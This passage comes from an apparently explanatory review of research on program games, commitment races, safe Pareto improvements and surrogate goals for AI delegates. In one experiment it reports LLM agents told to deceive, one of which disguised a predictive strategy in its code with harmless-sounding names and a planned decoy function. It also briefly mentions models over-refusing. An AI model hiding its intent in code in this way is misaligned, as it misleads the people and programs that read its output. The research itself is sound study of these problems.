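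Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. Each match consisted of ten games, and each game lasted ten rounds. Before each game, both copies wrote a new program after seeing the opponent's previous program and the results so far. The new programs could also read each other's current code while playing. The researchers ran each pairing ten times and gave each copy one of three instructions:

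- *Payoff-maximising* agents had to maximise their own score.
- *Cooperative* agents had to maximise their score as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent, but could defend themselves.
- *Deceptive* agents had to maximise their score and could mislead the opponent, including through the way they wrote their code.

The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game in which they moved around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points.

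These instructions changed the programs substantially. Another language model classified the strategies and found that cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against exploitation, and sometimes copied the opponent's methods. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints more than rarely. Payoff-maximising agents mixed defence with exploitation. All three types scored best against cooperative agents, but deceptive and payoff-maximising agents exploited cooperative agents only moderately.

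In one coin game, a deceptive agent noticed that its opponent always followed a simple rule for choosing coins. It planned to write a program that would predict the opponent's next move but look like a similar simple rule, with harmless-sounding names and a decoy function that would never affect play. The finished program used the harmless names but omitted the decoy, so a reader who followed its logic could still see the prediction step. Access to source code doesn't prevent deception if the reader judges a program by how it looks without following its logic.

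The programs read their opponents' code most in the first game and much less later. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, as agents settled on variants of tit for tat. Since the agents could study each other's programs between games, they had less need for programs that read code during play. Their cooperation therefore depended largely on repeated interaction rather than on the code-reading that supports cooperation in a single round.

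Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used replicator dynamics, as Duclaux and colleagues did, to see which instructions would survive competition. In the coin game, payoff-maximising agents took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable, so the starting mixture determined which type survived.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call these outcomes approximate program equilibria. But a program equilibrium requires that no other program would do better, and the simulation compares only three instructions, using one model and two games. Strategies such as tit for tat are common in the text that language models learn from, so simple cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma may not carry over to less familiar games.

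In a separate experiment, another model, DeepSeek-V3, was asked to write programs that cooperate with similar programs without requiring exact copies. Two independently written programs played 20 rounds in each of ten runs. They cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and after a round of mutual cooperation they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. This suggests that programs can cooperate without having identical text, which Howard's MIRROR requires. But the instructions also recommended starting cooperatively and using a strategy such as tit for tat when the comparison was inconclusive, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the cooperation came from recognising similar code.

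### One adviser for many players

In these experiments, each language model acts for one player. A widely used system may instead advise people on both sides of the same interaction. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) models a few systems that each advise a fixed share of a large population. The members of this population, called clients, meet at random to play a base game and follow their system's advice. Neither the clients nor the system has information about who advises their opponent. Each system's objective is to maximise the total payoff of its own clients.

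Each player in the model has a *role*, such as row player or column player. Shaki and colleagues prove that if each system advises clients in only one role, the one-shot meta-game has the same equilibrium outcomes as the base game. A system's clients then never play each other, so it can't help one client by asking another to make a sacrifice. It does best by telling each client to play a best response to the average behaviour of the other side.

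This changes when a system advises both roles. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout, where cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the opponent 3. If a system advises a share *s* of the players in each role, the opponent is also its client with probability *s*. Telling a client to cooperate therefore changes the total payoff of its clients by

3s − 1,

so the system recommends cooperation if *s* is above 1/3. Two systems with half the population each would both recommend it, and every client would get 3. With four equal systems, each would recommend defection, and every client would get 1.

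If one system advises 90% of the players and another advises the other 10%, the large system recommends cooperation and the small one defection. The large system's clients average 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while the small one's average 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7. Both groups get more than the 1 they would get if everyone defected. Shaki and colleagues show that in any Prisoner's Dilemma of this general kind, when one system advises a large enough share of the players, its clients do worse than its smaller rival's.

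Size has a different effect in other games. In a game with three roles where players share a prize if they choose the majority's action, the clients of the larger of two systems do better because they are more often in the majority. In another game with ten roles, players win a prize if exactly four people chose their action. One system advises five roles, another four and a third one. In the equilibrium that Shaki and colleagues describe, their clients average about 10, 12.25 and 0. The medium-sized system can form a winning group of exactly four, while the largest has to share its winnings with a fifth client who can't join the group.

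When the systems meet repeatedly, they can also punish one another, but they may be unable to tell which one to punish because they see how often people take each action, not which system recommended it. Shaki and colleagues prove that a folk theorem still holds. Any feasible payoffs that give every system more than its minimax payoff can be approximately sustained, with no system able to gain more than a negligible amount by deviating.

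In the proof, the systems take turns being under review. Suppose the system under review advises 10% of the row players, and all row players are supposed to cooperate. At random times, it tells those clients to defect as a test. If defection then rises by 12 percentage points, another system must also have deviated, and the review moves on to the next system. If unexplained changes never exceed 10 points but occur more often than the planned tests, the others punish the system under review.

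Cooperation in this model depends on clients following advice that may not be in their own interest. In the 90% example, a client of the large system could raise its average payoff from 2.7 to 3.7 by ignoring the recommendation and defecting, or by switching to the small system. If enough clients switched, the small system's share would pass 1/3 and it would start recommending cooperation too. Shaki and colleagues assume that clients comply and that the shares are fixed, and leave switching for future work. To support the assumption that clients comply, they cite a study in which participants agreed with incorrect answers from ChatGPT in 9 of 13 cases, but accepting a wrong answer is different from knowingly giving up money to benefit other clients.

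## When do competing commitments end in conflict, and can principals limit the damage?

In Chicken, a visible commitment to go straight works only if the other driver hasn't committed too. If both principals can commit unconditionally and at the same time, the meta-game is Chicken again, and in its mixed equilibrium they crash one time in four.

Crashes become more common if each driver can either commit to going straight or wait to see what the other does. A driver who waits will swerve if the other has committed. If both wait, suppose they play the mixed equilibrium of the ordinary game, which is worth 2 to each:

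| | Commit | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Commit** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Wait** | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

In two equilibria, only one driver commits, but each driver wants to be that one. In the mixed equilibrium, each commits two-thirds of the time. They crash 47% of the time, including crashes after both have waited, and each gets an average payoff of 4/3 instead of 2.

### The race to commit first

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that some agents will want to commit as soon as possible, sometimes with disastrous results. The argument concerns agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. In a game of Chicken, such an agent swerves if it learns that the other driver has committed to going straight, even if the other driver committed only to exploit this response. It would therefore rather commit before it finds out. The other driver has the same incentive,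 so both may commit before thinking about what the other will do.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes a case in which two systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. If verifying the other's commitment takes time, both may bind their successors before either discovers that the demands are incompatible. Each could instead promise to withdraw its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. But an opponent that knew about this promise could exploit it by demanding more, so each may prefer not to make it.

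*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argued that an agent can resist such pressure by making its own commitment before simulating the other agent. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thinks the proposal might keep a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster.

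A compulsory delay before commitments become binding would give both sides time to notice a clash. But each would then want the other to withdraw, so the contest could move to the end of the delay. Intelligence alone doesn't prevent clashes either. In the game above, each driver knows the odds of a crash and still commits two-thirds of the time.

### Conditional policies can clash too

Conditional commitments can support many agreements, and principals may choose different ones. In Chicken, suppose principal 1 submits one of Tennenholtz's exact-copy programs, under which driver 1 goes straight and driver 2 swerves, and principal 2 submits one with the roles reversed. Each program is part of a program equilibrium, but their texts differ, so both programs go straight as punishment and the drivers crash. Both principals get 0, less than their minimax payoff of 1.

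Appeals to fairness don't help if the principals have different ideas of what is fair. An agent trained to maximise the total payoff and one trained to equalise payoffs may each punish the other for defecting. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* cites work by Stastny and colleagues (2021) on the danger that agents will make incompatible demands.

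Principals can also clash because they misjudge each other. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe two principals whose AI assistants must agree on a time to meet. Slot 1 gives the principals 3 and 1, slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives them 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, both principals get 0. Each principal thinks the other has probably submitted a program that demands its principal's favourite slot but accepts the other principal's favourite when facing a program that never compromises. The best response to that belief is to submit a program that never compromises. Both principals do this, so their assistants choose different slots and both principals get 0.

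### Changing the game the delegates play

The principals could try to avoid a clash by agreeing on an outcome beforehand. In Chicken, they could flip a coin to decide who swerves. But Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that a player who expects the other to swerve won't see the coin flip as an improvement. A player who doesn't expect the other to swerve may still claim to expect it, to get a better deal.

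Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for agreements that don't depend on such predictions. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to the delegates' instructions that leaves no principal worse off, however the delegates would have played. In their main example, two countries want the same desert, which contains oil. Each leaves the decision to a commission, which can demand the desert or yield it, with or without raising an army.

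| | Army, demand | Army, yield | No army, demand | No army, yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Army, yield** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **No army, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **No army, yield** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The improvement works as follows:

1. By default, both commissions raise armies. Against an armed country, having an army yields at least −3 and having none yields −5. Against an unarmed country, having an army yields 5 and having none yields at most 2. This leaves the four outcomes in the top left, which resemble Chicken, with war if both countries demand the desert.
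2. The countries instead tell their commissions not to raise armies, and to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were worth −3 to each side. They could do this by tying the commissions' pay to these numbers.
3. The commissions now face the same four pairs of payoffs as before, so they demand or yield exactly as they would have done with armies.
4. If both demand the desert, each country really gets 1 instead of −3. Every other outcome is worth the same as before.

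Neither country has to estimate the risk of war. If the commissions play the symmetric equilibrium, each demands the desert a quarter of the time, so the change prevents a war one time in 16 and raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. Both countries gain more if war would have been more likely without the change.

Each country's instruction has to depend on the other's, because a country that disarmed unconditionally would get −5 if its rival sent an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that suitable programs can make any safe Pareto improvement a program equilibrium if the delegates' default play gives each principal at least its minimax payoff. In this example, each program would follow the scheme if the other did, and otherwise demand the desert with an army.

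The argument relies on two assumptions about the delegates. The first is that they never choose a strictly dominated action, and that removing such actions doesn't change how they play. This assumption may fail if they can make further commitments of their own or if they play repeatedly. The second is that delegates play two games the same way if the games differ only in action names and payoff scale. But names can affect how delegates play. If the commissions made bolder demands because no soldiers were involved, a country that would have got 2 might get only 1, and the change would no longer be safe. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest including any context that affects play in the description of the game.

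The same reasoning can help an outsider decide which game other people should play. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) shows that under natural assumptions like these two, an efficient algorithm can find which of a given set of games are safe improvements on others. With arbitrary assumptions about how play in different games is related, the problem is co-NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method for large cases.

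### Promises that others can check afterwards

In the desert example, each country must trust that the other's commission really treats a harmless clash as a disaster. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that others can verify only afterwards. In a *token game*, the players first promise what action they will take after each combination of symbolic moves, called tokens. Each player then writes down a token, and they reveal them at the same time. Anyone can later check whether the players' actions matched their promises.

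Here the players care about the real consequences of the tokens, so they can't simply replace a crash with something harmless. The token game must keep the incentives of the original game. Suppose both drivers must swerve whenever both write "straight", which gives each 3. Each driver would then do best to write "straight" whatever the other wrote, so both would get 3. But a driver who would otherwise have got 4 is worse off, so this isn't a safe Pareto improvement.

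Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve this problem with an outside buyer, to whom the drivers sell a security in advance. In the Chicken game used here, both drivers promise to swerve regardless of the tokens, which earns them 6 in total. They then make payments that leave each with what the tokens would have earned that driver in the original game. If both wrote "straight", each pays 3 to whoever holds the security. If only one did, the other pays 1 to that driver and 1 to the holder.

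If the buyer expects the mixed equilibrium, the security is worth 6 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/2 = 2. The drivers split the price, so each averages 2 + 1 = 3, and nobody crashes. Any price above zero makes both drivers better off than before. However, the buyer must not be able to influence the drivers, since it profits when they both write "straight". The drivers also mustn't commit to their tokens before the sale, because they could raise the price by making bad outcomes more likely. The price should stay hidden until they have played, so it doesn't change what they expect of each other.

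### How often do safe improvements exist?

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs and three to nine actions per player, and checked how often several methods could produce a safe Pareto improvement.

| Method | Share of games |
|---|---|
| Agree on a single outcome or lottery | 7.5% |
| Give delegates different goals and fewer actions | 6.4% |
| Token game | 9.0% |
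| Token game in which players can also destroy some of their payoff | 10.6% |
| Token game with payments between the players | 46.3% |

Changing the delegates' goals rarely works in random games. It can work only if the game contains another part with the same structure as the part the delegates would play, but with better outcomes. The desert game has such a part because the countries can have the same dispute without armies. Payments make improvements much more common, but only one player can gain in 71% of the games where token games with payments work. Both can gain in about 13% of all games.

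The players may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. When changing the delegates' goals worked, both players preferred the same improvement about 97% of the time. With token games and payments, they preferred different improvements in 63% of the games where both could gain. These figures depend on payoffs being random. Real disputes may more often resemble the desert game, in which a less damaging form of conflict can replace a more damaging one.

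### Renegotiating after a clash

A program can also keep its original demands and change only what happens when those demands conflict with another program's. DiGiovanni and colleagues call these renegotiation programs. Each contains a default program and a rule that replaces bad outcomes with better ones. When two renegotiation programs interact, they compute the outcome their defaults would produce. If that outcome is inefficient and both rules replace it with the same improvement, they play the improvement. Otherwise they play their defaults. In the scheduling example, both programs could replace a failed meeting with slot 3, so each principal would get 1 instead of 0.

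The principals might choose different replacements, which would recreate the original problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes. If the two sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap. Each program's set can depend on the other program, so a principal can offer a modest fallback without giving up a better deal that the other side would have accepted.

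Under certain assumptions, principals will always be willing to use programs that guarantee each of them at least its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. In Chicken, the efficient outcomes give the drivers 4 and 1, 3 and 3, or 1 and 4, so each is guaranteed 1, the payoff for swerving while the other drives straight. This is better than a crash but far below the 3 that each gets if both swerve, and further rounds of renegotiation may not bring them more.

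A principal can safely offer this fallback because it gives the other side no more than complete surrender would, so it doesn't reward them for provoking a clash. But the result assumes principals are certain that others won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that an opponent might look only at whether a program renegotiates, and demand more from those that do. It also warns that the published version offers the fallback to any program of the same type, so an opponent has little to lose by bargaining harder. Making the offer conditional may fix this, but the researchers have yet to confirm it formally.

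### Surrogate goals

In 2017, Tobias Baumann proposed a related way to make threats less harmful. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has an AI agent that decides how to respond, and he gives it a *surrogate goal* of caring as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing her from spending it on the advertisements.

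Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This would cost her the same, and Bob's agent is just as likely to give in. But if the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, Bob's business is unharmed. If the agent cares equally about the business and the surrogate goal, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore describes a version in which the agent cares slightly more about the surrogate goal.

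Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can behave this way. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and compared four methods:

- A single prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trains the model to respond to threats to burn money as it responds to ordinary threats.
- A three-step method uses separate prompts to detect a threat to burn money, translate it into an ordinary threat, and respond to the translation.
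- A variant of the three-step method uses a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

The three-step method keeps the response separate so that the model has no information that the threat is harmless. If the first two steps work, the model responds to the threat as it would to any other.

The researchers wanted the model to give in to a threat to burn money as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary threat, so they measured how closely the two probabilities matched instead of reporting a simple success rate. Fine-tuning gave the closest match, the three-step method was slightly behind, and the single prompt did much worse. But they fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and that model refused to translate so many threats that the three-step method gave results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The other models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are also old by now.

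The methods differed more in their side effects. A model with this surrogate goal shouldn't try to save money from burning when nobody is making a threat. In 1,216 such situations, the three-step method changed the model's probability of acting by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The change was slightly over 5 points for the single prompt when the model reasoned step by step, about 9 for fine-tuned models, and more than 10 for the single prompt without reasoning. The single prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on tests of general ability, mainly because the model refused more questions.

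In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers added instructions to prevent this. Without them, a model could have passed the main test by giving in to everything. The tests didn't include a real threatener, so they don't show whether Alice would notice the surrogate goal, believe in it and change her threat.

### Would the other side go along?

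Once Alice has threatened only to burn money, Bob would like to override his agent and refuse, because refusing does him no harm. If she expects this, she will threaten to run the advertisements instead. Koçkesen and Ok's tough delegate had the same weakness when its principal could renegotiate. In the desert example, a country that knew its rival was unarmed could gain by abandoning the agreement and sending an army. These schemes therefore need the same protection against secret or late changes as any other commitment.

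If Alice ignores the surrogate goal and threatens to run the advertisements, she gains nothing and Bob is no worse off than without the surrogate goal, as long as the agent responds to that threat as it did before. Bob could push her towards the harmless threat by making his agent less willing to give in to ordinary ones. But if she failed to notice, the agent would refuse more often and she might carry out more of her threats.

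Making conflict less damaging could also encourage bolder demands, just as insurance can encourage people to take more risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two conditions that a party might require before joining a scheme. The weaker condition is that the other side's demands don't depend on whether the party joins. The stronger one also requires those demands to be the same as if the other side had known from the start that the party wouldn't join. If the other side demands 60% either way, but would have demanded only 50% had it known the party wouldn't join, the first condition is met but the second isn't. Researchers disagree about whether the second is necessary.

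The two sides might also insist on different schemes. Suppose the countries in the desert example had a second way to settle an unarmed clash, in which the first country took the desert peacefully. The first country would prefer this scheme and the second would prefer the original. Either scheme would prevent war, so Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a principal could accept whichever one the other side demands, if it can't be safely improved further. But a principal that is known to accept any scheme can expect to get the one that favours its opponent.

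Earlier commitments can also rule out such schemes. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a developer that forbids its AI system from changing its goals without human approval. If a war between AI systems had killed everyone who could give approval, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The group suggests allowing an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult anyone.
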